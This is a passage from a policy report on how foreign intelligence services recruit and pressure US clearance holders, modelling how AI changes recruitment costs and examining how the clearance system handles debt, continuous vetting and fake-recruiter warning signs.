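Service members make good targets for extortion partly because of the rules meant to protect secrets. Criminals know that service members "often have security clearances and are held to a higher ...", an Army investigations spokesman said in the Army News Service's *Investigators urge vigilance as 'sextortion' scam continues to target Soldiers*. For someone whose pay depends on a clearance, being reported to an employer may be more frightening than having the material published. Scarbeck's visitors threatened to tell his embassy, and Metsavas kept quiet to protect his career. Debbins feared the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, which barred openly gay people from the US armed forces. Employers can remove some threats by changing what they punish, as the US armed forces did when that policy ended in 2011.

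Reporting an approach early removes the blackmailer's threat to tell the employer, because the employer already knows. It also does the person far less harm than reporting late. When Metsavas came home from Smolensk in 2007, he had given the Russians only his signature, and no one contacted him again for a year. Reporting it that year would have been embarrassing, but once he had passed on secrets, it would have meant confessing to treason. Arnold Sinisalu, the head of Estonia's security service, said in Postimees' *Metsavas committed treason for ten years* that Metsavas had cut off his own escape route, and that officials should report any approach immediately.

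That advice works only if people trust the response. Maddox said that young airmen hesitate because they are embarrassed and fear for their careers, so the Air Force offers an anonymous tip line. He tells victims not to pay, to stop replying and to keep the evidence. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, which helps even when the extortionist is beyond the reach of American police.

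Reporting does less for people whose relatives or lovers are in the foreign service's power. The embassy could have forgiven Scarbeck's affair, but it couldn't have released Discher from a Polish police station. After Russia kidnapped an Estonian security officer and held him for a year, Estonia advised its soldiers and officials not to travel there. The advice made another case like Smolensk less likely, but the GRU then used Metsavas's father as the courier. In such cases, an employer can move the threatened person to work that doesn't involve secrets, which gives the foreign service less reason to keep threatening the family.

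## What AI makes cheaper and what it does not

A recruiter must find a person, then pay, flatter or threaten them, and then manage them for as long as they supply intelligence. Each step costs money, and AI doesn't cut all the costs equally. A simple model of what one source costs helps to show where AI would save money and where the savings would stop.

### The price of one source

Let a be the cost of finding and contacting one person, and r the share of those people who reply. Let d be the cost of developing one respondent through conversation and trial assignments, and v the share of respondents who become useful sources. Let h be the cost of handling one source. A foreign intelligence service then needs 1/v respondents for each source, and has to contact 1/(r × v) people to get them, so one source costs

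a/(r × v) + d/v + h.

Suppose, with invented figures, that contacting one person costs $50 (a), 2 percent of those contacted go on to be developed (r), developing each one costs $1,000 (d), 2 percent of those developed become sources (v), and handling a source costs $20,000 (h). The service contacts 2,500 people and develops 50 of them to gain one source, at a total cost of $195,000. If AI cuts a to $1 and d to $200, the source costs $32,500, a sixth as much. Handling rises from about a tenth of the total cost to more than 60 percent. Making contact free would then save only another $2,500.

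The table varies the inputs one or two at a time.

| Invented case | Finding and contacting | Developing | Handling | Cost per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $125,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $195,000 |
| With AI | $2,500 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $32,500 |
| With AI, reply rate up to 5% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $31,000 |
| With AI, reply rate down to 0.2% | $25,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
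| Before AI, v only 0.2% | $1,250,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $1,770,000 |
| With AI, v only 0.2% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $145,000 |

Once contact is cheap, better messages hardly matter. Raising the reply rate from 2 to 5 percent, roughly the improvement that personalised AI emails achieved over generic ones at Braunschweig, saves $1,500 per source. The last two rows show why handling's share of the cost should be read with caution. If only one respondent in 500 becomes a useful source, AI still makes each source about twelve times cheaper, but developing people remains the largest cost and handling is only 14 percent. Nobody outside the services knows v, the share of respondents who become useful sources, so outsiders cannot tell which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

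The sixfold saving also depends on the $50 starting price, which may be too high. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves researching four people and writing an email to each by hand, which took about 34 minutes per person. Their automated system did the same work for roughly four cents. At the average American hourly wage they use, $34.55, the manual work costs nearly $20. At the Russian average of $5.47, it costs about $3. If a is $3, a source costs $77,500 before AI, and AI makes it 2.4 times cheaper instead of six times. Analysts with good English and some knowledge of defence earn more than the average, so the real figure for a service is probably in between.

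Job advertisements reduce the first cost without any AI. Jun Wei Yeo's advertisement brought in 400 applicants. If placing one like it costs $500, each applicant costs $1.25, the first term of the formula falls to about $60, and a source costs about $70,000 even if people do all the developing. Moving from messages to advertisements then saves about $125,000 per source, and adding AI saves another $40,000. The saving from AI may be smaller than that, because software can't reduce what the service pays its recruits. Korbein Schultz's client paid him $200 for his first draft, which equals the entire budget assumed here for developing one person with AI.

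### When people stop answering

Heiding and colleagues say in a footnote that the profits they estimate from AI phishing may last only until people and companies adapt. In the model, adaptation lowers the reply rate, r. With AI's lower costs, r would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.03 percent, or one reply for every 3,300 messages, for a source to cost as much as it did before AI. Because that fall is so large, distrust at first seems to be weak protection.

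But the number of people to write to is limited. At 0.03 percent, each source requires messages to about 165,000 people, so writing once to all 5.4 million people in the US national security population would produce 33 sources. At the original 2 percent, it would produce more than 2,000. Herbig's database contains 209 American spies from nearly seventy years, so the original rates are almost certainly too high for the population as a whole, even if many spies were never caught.

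Distrust may harm the recruiter more if it sets in after the target replies. If r halves, the cost with AI rises from $32,500 to $35,000. If v halves because people answer and then grow wary, the cost rises to $45,000, since the service has wasted conversations as well as messages. A clearance holder who replies politely, writes one harmless paper and then declines costs a recruiter more than one who deletes the message.

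Fake offers from other senders also lower the reply rate. Fraudsters, hackers and several foreign services write to the same inboxes, and none has a reason to send fewer messages for the others' sake. Honest recruiters get fewer replies too, which gives hiring platforms a commercial reason to care about the problem.

### What stays expensive

Handling includes checking that the source is real and that the information is true. If half of the sources who reach that stage are decoys or people inventing material, each genuine one costs $65,000 instead of $32,500. The false information may do much more harm than the wasted money. The FBI fed Ed Peng's ministry worthless secrets for four years, and cheaper messaging would not have helped its officers notice.

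AI probably makes it harder for an intelligence service to check what its recruits tell it. A recruit who earns several hundred dollars for a report on Indo-Pacific defence can ask a chatbot to write it from public sources and add a plausible hint of inside knowledge. Counterintelligence officers could also use AI to pose as many more invented sergeants with money problems than they could by hand. The service can use a model to compare a report with everything else it holds, which would catch crude inventions. But a claim that nobody else has made is both the most valuable kind and the hardest to check, and somebody still has to decide whether to believe it.

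Moving documents and money also remains difficult. Schultz could photograph papers and send them through an app, but people with access to well-protected systems can't take a phone into the rooms where those systems are used. Payments leave records with banks and payment companies, which is presumably why the operators of the 13 seized sites used fictitious account holders and cryptocurrency. Recruits also have to explain the income. None of this involves much writing or searching, where language models save the most labour.

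The invented $20,000 for handling is probably low, since Schultz received about $42,000 in payments alone. If h is $60,000, which covers those payments and some staff time, AI cuts the cost of a source from $235,000 to $72,500, and handling makes up 83 percent of the lower figure.

Contacting more people raises the risk of exposure. If one in every thousand people contacted reports the approach, a service that writes to 50 people has a 5 percent chance of being reported at least once, and one that writes to 2,500 has a 92 percent chance. A lost persona is easy to replace, but a shared website or payment account can lead investigators from one recruit to the next, and the affidavit for the 13 sites listed seven people. Officers who work from home territory already avoided the danger of arrest before generative AI, so AI does not reduce that risk for them.

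Handling also takes trusted staff, whom a service can't hire as fast as it can buy computing. In the example, $1.95 million pays for ten sources before AI and 60 after it, but 60 sources need six times as much handling. If the service has only enough experienced officers for ten, it can save money or choose ten better sources, but it can't gain the other 50.

Some of the handling labour is paperwork, however, and there is fairly good evidence that AI is used for this kind of work. The people running the Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI described in February 2026 used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse the scam's accounts and track the performance of its departments. Russian influence operators whom OpenAI banned in October seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians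 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Intelligence officers also write many reports. If half of the invented $20,000 handling cost were staff time and AI removed four fifths of that, handling would fall to $12,000 and the total cost of a source to $24,500. The payments would remain, and somebody would still have to answer for the source.

### Who becomes worth approaching

A lower cost per source makes less valuable sources worth recruiting. Schultz sold at least 92 documents, and his client said such documents usually sold for $1,000 each, so they were worth roughly $92,000. Under the invented figures, he would not have been worth recruiting at $195,000 but would have been well worth it at $32,500. Yet his client recruited him about five months before ChatGPT's release. Either the service valued his documents well above their price, or recruiting someone like him already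 cost much less than $195,000. The second explanation is quite likely, because his client found him on a freelance site.

Cheaper recruitment should let intelligence services go beyond junior staff and recruit people who hold no secrets, a group the Five Eyes bulletin has already warned. Their small pieces of information are worth little until somebody combines them, and services used to lack the analysts to do that for thousands of minor reports. Language models can read them all, which may matter as much as the savings on recruitment because it raises the value V of a junior source instead of lowering the cost C.

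Intelligence services still pursue important targets. The bulletin came about six months after Britain's security service, MI5, warned members of Parliament that Chinese spies were trying to reach them through LinkedIn, The Record reported. Methods that take less effort per target let a service pursue clerks as well as ministers, though a minister would still warrant an officer's personal attention.

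AI makes it less valuable for a recruiter to know in advance who is in debt. Suppose debt doubles v, from 2 to 4 percent, so that a recruiter who could select indebted people would need to approach half as many people. Before AI, that would save $87,500 per source, or 45 percent. With AI, it saves $6,250, or 19 percent. When conversation is cheap, a recruiter can send a paid offer to everybody, and people who are short of money identify themselves by responding.

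This conclusion is weaker than it looks for two reasons. If v is only 0.2 percent to begin with, doubling it still saves 43 percent after AI, and the rarer willing recruits are, the more careful selection saves. Selection also halves the number of people contacted, which reduces the number who might report the approach, and a cautious service might use financial data mainly to stay unnoticed. Either way, people in money trouble would receive more offers, including those who had never posted about their debts.

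### What Google and OpenAI found in 2026

Some officials and analysts, including Nicholas Eftimiades after the FBI seized the consulting sites, say AI changes the scale of this targeting. Semafor reported in June that the Five Eyes warning reflected concern that Beijing was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. The warning itself never mentions AI, and Semafor does not identify who held that concern.

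Google Threat Intelligence Group's position changed during 2026. In February it said it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally altered the threat. It also said that AI could bypass much of the manual labour of profiling victims, which would lower a in the model. In May it described a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI, with models gathering information while people concentrated on strategy. It still saw no breakthrough in influence campaigns.

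The September edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, went further. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summed it up as criminals and states increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. The title of the November edition described such activity as having crossed "a significant threshold". Google now says that attackers run AI systems that study software updates, identify the flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it without human involvement, according to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (The Hill, 2026). John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, added that the attacks use no groundbreaking methods but exploit unfixed flaws with "much greater speed and scale". Google has a commercial interest in the warning, and *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense*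 (Google, 2026) presents the company's AI defence product alongside it. But the reported change is specific, and the February judgment no longer describes hacking.

It may still describe the recruitment of people. An attack on software works or fails, usually within minutes, and the attacker can repeat it on every computer with the same flaw. Hackers have to sort what they steal, but they don't have to pay or reassure a source, or worry that the source will have second thoughts. In the model's terms, h is small and the attacker learns v almost at once. Automation therefore helps with nearly every step of hacking, but mostly with the early steps of recruitment.

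OpenAI's findings have changed less. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. In February 2026, OpenAI said that AI-written content was not "the decisive factor". The best evidence for this came from a Russian content farm, where some posts got tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch got almost none. The Chinese harassment campaign that OpenAI described at the same time had its own AI models but still employed at least hundreds of people.

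Two later publications support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two probably Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons. Most of the posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity in the lowest of six impact categories. In October it described a Russian front called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published material seemed to be original work by these employees, not AI text. The Russian operators had a chatbot that could write such research in minutes, but they still recruited people. Local staff can visit places, interview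 others and put a real name on the work, and a service looking for secrets needs human sources for similar reasons.

These findings are about propaganda and fraud, so they apply to espionage only by analogy. An influence campaign needs a large audience, but a recruiter may be satisfied with one reply in ten thousand, so poor average results are less of a problem for the recruiter. OpenAI's evidence is therefore less reassuring about spying than about propaganda. It better supports the narrower claim that operators with access to good models still employ many people.

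The two companies' findings and the officials' warnings conflict less than they appear to. Google's evidence concerns speed and quantity, OpenAI's concerns results, and the warnings are mostly about how many offers people will receive. AI has very probably made fake offers cheaper and more numerous, but there is no public sign yet that it has multiplied working sources. In the model, the gap between the two effects appears large, though it would narrow if intelligence services came to trust software to handle sources.

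### Iran's cheap recruits

Iran recruited Israelis for small errands; Roy Mizrahi, for example, photographed a street sign for about $34. This recruitment is a useful comparison because it relied on volume.

Most of the costs that stay high in classic espionage hardly arise here. The early tasks require no access to secrets, so almost anyone in the country can do them. A photograph of a street sign needs little checking. A recruit who is arrested knows little, and the handler can look for another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that contacting one person costs $3 of human labour, 2 percent reply, developing each respondent costs $50, one respondent in five does some work, and handling each recruit costs $500. Each recruit then costs $1,500 in total. Free AI messages and conversation could save up to $1,000 of that, but the operation is affordable without them. Reports of these cases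 describe private messages, small payments and simple errands, all of which a person with a phone can manage. The Iranian accounts that OpenAI banned in October 2026 were instead used to run fake journalist identities.

The campaign also shows that recruits can save a service effort. Mizrahi and two conscripts allegedly sought new Iranian handlers after losing their first ones, so recruiting them again took almost no effort. But the campaign led to dozens of indictments, and a service could not accept that rate of loss among sources with access to real secrets, each of whom might have taken months to develop.

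The two conscripts were air force technicians, which is the most relevant detail for clearance holders. A recruiter who offers small sums to enough strangers will sometimes reach people with access by chance. This happens more easily in a country with conscription than in the United States, where about one adult in fifty belongs to the national security population.

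## How the clearance system treats debt

Cheaper recruiting would bring clearance holders more offers of easy money, and some would reach people who badly need it. The US government relies mainly on the clearance system to find out which holders are in financial trouble and decide what to do about it. It can leave an indebted employee alone, look for a repayment plan, or take away the clearance their pay depends on. Employees know this, so how the system treats debt also affects whether they mention it.

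### What Guideline F says

Every federal agency must use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) when it decides on a clearance. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy. Debt falls under Guideline F, "Financial Considerations", one of the thirteen guidelines.

Guideline F treats unpaid debt mainly as evidence of character. Someone who doesn't pay may lack self-control, judgment or the willingness to follow rules, and so may be careless with secrets. Money trouble can also be a symptom of gambling, drinking, drug use or mental illness. People who owe more than they can manage may turn to crime or other dubious ways of raising money, but the guideline gives only one sentence to this motive, which is the one recruiters exploit. It also covers unexplained wealth, because the money may come from espionage.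 About a fifth of the spies in Herbig's study had shown such wealth.

Nine financial conditions can count against a person. They include being unable to pay debts, being unwilling to pay them whether or not the person can afford to, a history of missed obligations, fraud, spending beyond one's means, unfiled tax returns, borrowing to gamble and hiding gambling losses.

Seven conditions can count in the person's favour, including that the problem is old and unlikely to recur, or that the person has good grounds to dispute the debt. Debt caused by events largely beyond the person's control, such as job loss, illness, divorce or predatory lending, can also be excused, but only if the person "acted responsibly under the circumstances". Counselling counts if it comes from a legitimate source and the problem is clearly coming under control. Repayment counts if the person started it in good faith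 and is keeping to it. An American soldier trapped in debt by the kind of lender that Taiwan's prosecutors described could presumably cite predatory lending, provided he had reported it.

The guidelines set no maximum debt. Adjudicators, the officials who decide, weigh the person's whole record and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. They can approve a clearance with a warning about future conduct.

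### Three contested cases

When the Defense Department intends to deny a contractor's employee a security clearance, it sends a statement of reasons. The employee can answer it and ask for a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide for job seekers, describes the hearing as adversarial, with a lawyer representing the government. Once the employee has admitted the debts or the government has proved them, the employee must show why the debts should not count against them. The office publishes its decisions without the employees' names.

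Ross (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 26-00136*, granted a clearance to a 37-year-old Army veteran who worked as a compliance analyst for a defence contractor. He had four overdue debts totalling about $32,787. He admitted that he had mismanaged his money after leaving the Army, and had wavered between paying the debts and waiting for them to drop off his credit report. In 2025 his father, who lived with him, was diagnosed with brain cancer. Late that year he decided to pay his debts to protect his clearance. He sold a car for $13,000 and used the money to help pay off a separate loan of about $16,000 at 23.99 percent interest. A higher disability rating increased his income and cut his insurance and housing costs.

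The department sent its statement of reasons in March 2026. By June he had settled the two smallest debts and begun paying $500 a month towards the largest, which stood at $25,847. At that rate he would need more than four years to clear it, though he said he would increase the payments. He planned to settle the fourth debt with a lump sum. Ross quoted an earlier ruling that applicants need not be free of debt, but must have a credible plan and have taken significant steps to carry it out.

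In *ISCR Case No. 25-00197* (2026), the Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals upheld the refusal of a clearance to a contractor's chief technology officer. He had three overdue debts totalling about $36,700, most of it from a luxury car he had returned in 2021. He said he had stopped paying to help his family during the pandemic. He listed the debts on his application in May 2024 and discussed them with an investigator that October, but he made no payment until December 2025, nine months after his statement of reasons and a month before his hearing. The judge thought that paying so late undermined his claim of good faith.

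This man could easily have paid his debts. He earned about $360,000 a year, had about $68,000 in his bank account, and by his own budget had $12,654 a month to spare, enough to clear all three debts in three months. A recruiter looking for somebody desperate would have had little reason to choose him. He lost his case because he had ignored his creditors for years, which the judge took as evidence of how he would treat other obligations.

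The two men's timelines differ less than the judges' language suggests. The analyst had also left his debts unpaid for years, and his first documented payment on any of the four came two months after his statement of reasons. But Ross believed him when he said he had decided to pay before then, and his budget and the sale of the car supported his account.

A third applicant was refused a clearance even though he had started repaying his debts. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00822* (2026), he owed about $47,000 on 12 credit card accounts. In 2019 a debt consolidation company had advised him to stop paying his creditors and pay the company instead, and a few months later he lost his job. By his hearing he had settled one account and was keeping up payments on five. But four of those arrangements came only after creditors had sued him, and he had not contacted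 the creditors for the other six. The board upheld the refusal, writing that "repayment alone does not establish mitigation" because the process is meant to judge reliability, not to collect debts.

Another guide, *Debt Consolidation, Payment Plans, and Bankruptcy*, says that a consolidation loan counts in a person's favor only after months of documented payments, not when they sign it. A commercial debt company's advice may therefore suit a customer's budget but still damage their clearance.

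Applicants can predict little about the result from the size of their debt. FAS's *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* mentions refusals over debts of about $24,000 and $87,517, and the analyst's successful case involved an amount between the two. Applicants also cannot rely much on earlier cases. The technology officer's lawyer cited 73 decisions by other judges, but the board replied that each case must be judged on its own merits.

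### How often debt costs a clearance

Clearances are rarely denied or revoked. In fiscal year 2021, the Defense Department's adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22 percent, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. This is the best recent figure, but it is imprecise because the total also includes decisions about job suitability and identity cards. Rates also vary by agency. In a table from six years earlier, the CIA's rate was 8.5 percent and the Defense Intelligence Agency's was 0.0 percent.

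The breakdowns by reason come from earlier years. Dice's *Why You're Rejected for Security Clearances* (2015) reports that 752 applicants were flagged for finances in 2014 and 312 for personal conduct, the next most common reason on its list. ClearanceJobs' *Top Issues in 2016 for Security Clearance Denials* (2016) reports that financial issues outnumbered all others combined in the 1,142 hearings held in the first eleven months of 2016. If finances caused half of the 1,810 refusals in 2021, about 900 people failed to get or keep a clearance because of money that year.

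Debt is the most common reason for losing a clearance, but few people lose one. An employee who knows only the first fact will be more frightened than the evidence justifies. The refusal rate understates the damage, though, because it excludes people who withdraw their applications and people whose employers reassign them or let them go while a decision is pending.

### Continuous vetting

Until recently the government rechecked clearance holders at fixed intervals. A 2017 schedule called for a new investigation every six years for top secret clearances and every ten for secret ones, so a debt that began just after one investigation could go unnoticed for years. Continuous vetting replaces that schedule with automated checks. RAND, a research institute, lists enrolment in continuous vetting as the last of six steps in vetting a new employee.

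Enrolled people have signed forms allowing the government to search records. Computer systems then compare their details with incoming data from government and commercial sources, including criminal and terrorism databases, public records and credit reports. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs the service for most agencies, doesn't make it easy to learn more. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, found that published lists of the data categories contradict one another.

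A new entry, such as an arrest or a seriously overdue loan, can produce an alert. Security staff at DCSA check whether it concerns the right person, whether the agency already knew and whether it matters. If it might matter, investigators gather more facts, and an adjudicator applies the same guidelines as for a new applicant. Under the guidelines, when the person already holds a clearance, the adjudicator should consider whether they reported the problem voluntarily, answered truthfully, sought help and are likely to resolve it, and whether to suspend the clearance in the meantime. The outcome can be no action, a warning, conditions on the clearance, or a statement of reasons like those in the three cases.

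By June 2026 continuous vetting covered 78 percent of everyone the federal government vets, including staff without access to classified information, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Agencies enrolled their national security staff first, and most of the people not covered are other employees. ExecutiveGov reported in September that about 948,000 of the people enrolled, roughly a quarter, worked for contractors.

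The number of alerts has varied widely. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars of an official chart that gives no figures, and estimates that alerts peaked near 125,000 a quarter that summer and fell to about 50,000 a quarter the following winter. The council has not explained the drop. In late 2025 there were about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or between four and five a year.

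Although there are fewer alerts, the number awaiting a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An executive at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts, ExecutiveGov reports. She wanted DCSA to tell companies how long alerts take to resolve and to let their security officers help resolve them. For an employee with an overdue loan, months of waiting may do more harm than the eventual decision.

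Credit reports show missed payments on bank loans and cards, but usually not money owed to a bookmaker, a friend or an illegal lender. Those are the debts that mattered in the Taiwanese cases and probably in the South Korean one. An employee worried about a credit check may even prefer a lender who doesn't report loans, and a foreign intelligence service could supply one.

### The unfinished reform

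Continuous vetting is part of a wider reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018 and was due to finish by the end of fiscal year 2026, a date the government has since moved to the end of fiscal year 2028. The reform is partly in place. Agencies scheduled only 73 periodic reinvestigations in the spring of 2026, down from 7,716 in one quarter a year earlier, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June, with a few exceptions. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended them for contractors' staff, who must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Each update gives them a chance to disclose a debt, though they may be tempted to leave it out.

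The reform depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services, which the Defense Department has been building since 2016 and first expected to complete in 2019. Czyz told Congress that the department spent $2.4 billion on this system and the older ones it will replace up to 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The department paused development in 2024 to rethink its approach, and now aims to finish in fiscal year 2027. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because programme officials have not worked out which delays would hold up the rest of the work. At least 46 percent of the reform milestones that depend on the system slipped between April 2025 and January 2026.

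Older systems run continuous vetting in the meantime. National security staff are on the second of its three planned versions, and the council expects them to reach the third, which checks more sources, in fiscal year 2028. The council rates the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor", its second-lowest grade, because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

Britain has kept longer gaps between checks than the United States. Its Security Check, the usual clearance for regular access to secret material, includes a credit check and is normally renewed after ten years. Developed Vetting, for top secret material, adds a questionnaire about personal finances and a long interview, and normally lasts seven years. These intervals are close to the old American ones. Between renewals, the authorities depend much more on the holder or a manager to report a problem, so an employee's willingness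 to talk about debt matters more in Britain than in the United States, where vetting will find many ordinary debts whether or not anyone mentions them.

### Why people hide debts

Someone with a hidden debt needs money, and a recruiter could also threaten to tell their employer about the debt, just as they could with payments the person had already accepted. Under the guidelines' rules on personal conduct, concealing something that leaves a person open to pressure from a foreign service is itself a reason to refuse a clearance, and taking steps to reduce that exposure counts in the person's favour.

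Lying about a debt is usually worse than having it. In another Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, the department alleged that the applicant had five overdue debts totaling about $25,100 and had falsified a 2022 application by leaving them out. A judge denied the clearance in February 2026, and the applicant appealed. According to Dice's figures, judges denied clearances to 80 percent of the people flagged for personal conduct, a category that includes lying on the forms but also covers much else.

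Even so, a frightened person may reasonably think that hiding a debt is safer. Let u be the chance of losing the clearance after reporting the debt, k the chance that a hidden debt comes to light, and w the chance of losing the clearance if it does. Hiding looks safer whenever

k × w < u.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a debt carries a 15 percent risk (u), that hiding it carries a 50 percent risk if it is discovered (w), and that the person expects to pay it off in two years. If investigations happen every ten years, the chance that one finds the debt in that time (k) is about 20 percent, so hiding it carries a 10 percent risk and is safer than reporting it. If continuous vetting raises k to 90 percent, hiding carries a 45 percent risk and reporting is much safer. For a debt to an illegal lender, k might still be 5 percent even under continuous vetting, and hiding would again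 look safer.

People's beliefs about u matter as much as its true value. Someone who thinks that admitting a debt carries an even chance of losing the clearance will hide it at every value of k in that example. Published decisions encourage this belief because they cover only contested cases, a selection bias they share with databases of convicted spies. A worried sergeant searching online will find many people refused clearances over debts of $25,000 or $40,000, and nothing about the far larger number whose debts an adjudicator reviewed and accepted.

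The official reply is that debt handled openly can usually be mitigated. The guidelines support this, since they list voluntary reporting first among the points an adjudicator must consider about a current clearance holder. The low overall refusal rate also supports it, though that rate covers people with and without debts. But the technology officer had disclosed everything and still lost. Disclosure protects a person from the charge of lying, though the person still needs a plan for the debt. An employer who tells staff only that honesty will be rewarded is overstating the protection the rules provide.

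Direct evidence that people avoid seeking help over debt is hard to find. The closest parallel is mental health. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, gives figures against the "pervasive myth" that psychological problems commonly cost troops their clearances. Dice's 2014 count agrees, with three applicants flagged for mental health and 752 for finances. The comparison suggests that fear can spread among troops with little basis, but that the fear about debt is better founded, so it would be a mistake to tell soldiers that both are myths.

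The council counts alerts about matters already reported separately from alerts about unreported ones, and Jones's estimate of about 50,000 a quarter covers only the second group. Many of those may be trivial, or too recent or minor to fall under the reporting rules, which cover bankruptcies and debts more than 120 days overdue. A credit report usually shows a missed payment after about 30 days, so an alert can arrive before the person has to report the debt. The council doesn't say how many alerts concern money. If it published that number and the number that ended with the person keeping the clearance, employees could estimate u.

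### Reducing the debt itself

Screening for debt identifies very few spies, so it makes more sense to reduce money trouble generally than to look for dangerous debtors. The United States has done this mostly for service members. The Military Lending Act of 2006 caps the annual cost of most consumer loans to active-duty troops and their families at 36 percent. The cap was aimed at payday lenders, whose short-term loans could cost 400 percent a year. An older law lets people entering service reduce the interest on their existing debts to 6 percent.

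Economists disagree about how much the cap helps. *In Harm's Way?* (Carrell and Zinman, 2014) compared airmen sent to bases in states with different lending laws and found that access to payday loans lowered their job performance and made them less likely to stay in the service. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Carter and Skimmyhorn, 2017) studied Army soldiers and found few harmful effects from the loans. Neither study examined espionage, which is far too rare to detect in such data. Together they suggest that the cap may help some young borrowers but is unlikely to change the force's finances much overall.

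The cap also leaves out most of the people in this section's cases, because it doesn't cover contractors' staff, civilian employees or veterans. The judge called the rate on the compliance analyst's loan exorbitant, but it was well below 36 percent, so the law would have permitted the loan even if the analyst had still been in uniform. No cap stops an illegal lender, such as the one who allegedly collected intelligence from Taiwanese officers in place of repayment.

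Army Emergency Relief and similar societies for the other services offer interest-free loans and grants to troops who can't cover rent, a car repair or a family emergency. This aid competes directly with the quick cash that espionage recruiters offer. Lending totals would not show what borrowers would otherwise have done, so the effect on security can only be inferred. The loans are also small, and a few hundred dollars would not have changed much for someone like Kevin Mallory, who owed $200,000.

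Another advantage of free financial counselling on military bases is that the guidelines recognise it. But the technology officer's financial education course wasn't enough, because he paid nothing towards his debts until just before his hearing. Counselling would protect clearances best if people got it when they were only a payment or two behind, but they would have to trust that asking for help won't count against them in their security file.

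Government shutdowns cause some money trouble. During the record shutdown of late 2025, the Army warned that espionage recruiters were looking for financially insecure staff. The administration used unspent research money to keep paying troops, but many civilian employees missed pay. A 2019 law guarantees federal employees their wages once a shutdown ends, but it doesn't cover contractors' staff, who may never recover their lost pay. Paying federal employees on time would cost almost nothing extra, because the government already has to pay them the same wages a few weeks later.

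## Exposing and shutting down fake recruiters

Prompt pay and cheap loans would leave fewer clearance holders short of money, but recruiters could still write to all of them. So governments, platforms and AI companies also warn possible targets, remove false accounts and advertisements, seize websites and sometimes play along with recruiters to learn more. Most of these measures have had some success, though several recruiters continued after being exposed.

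### Which warning signs last

In April 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which coordinates American counterintelligence, warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as employers. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* lists six signs of a false recruiter: pay too high for the work, flattery, urgency, supposedly exclusive offers, hiring that takes weeks instead of months, and requests for reports on harmless topics followed by demands for information that isn't public.

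The list matches what fake recruiters do. According to OpenAI, the Nimbus Hub operators asked ChatGPT for urgent subject lines, flattery, and promises of good pay and relaxing work. Fake recruiters can't easily drop the flattery and good pay, because these bring replies. But honest headhunters use both, so neither sign means much alone.

Generative AI has made appearances a less reliable way to spot fake recruiters. Canada's edition of the Five Eyes bulletin tells readers to look for profile pictures that turn up elsewhere online, spelling mistakes, and company websites with broken links. The table compares these signs with ones that depend on what the recruiter wants.

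| Warning sign | Can AI hide it? |
|---|---|
| The profile picture belongs to someone else | Yes, with a generated face |
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | Yes |
| A thin or broken company website | Mostly, though a new site still has no history |
| Payment in cryptocurrency or from an unconnected person's account | No |
| Requests for information that isn't public | No, since getting it is the purpose |

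Training focused on the last two signs would stay useful for longer, but those signs appear late. In late 2025, a sham firm called Foresight and Strategy approached a former State Department official about Venezuela and interviewed the official online. The official grew suspicious when the firm then asked for a 1,000-word brief that drew on conversations with former colleagues, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026). Researchers had already exposed the firm, so a search for its name before the interview might have revealed the deception.

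A casual check is enough to expose some fronts. After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation into China's pressure on its critics abroad, someone calling himself William Harrison, from a Singapore firm, offered its reporters $300 an article. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name.

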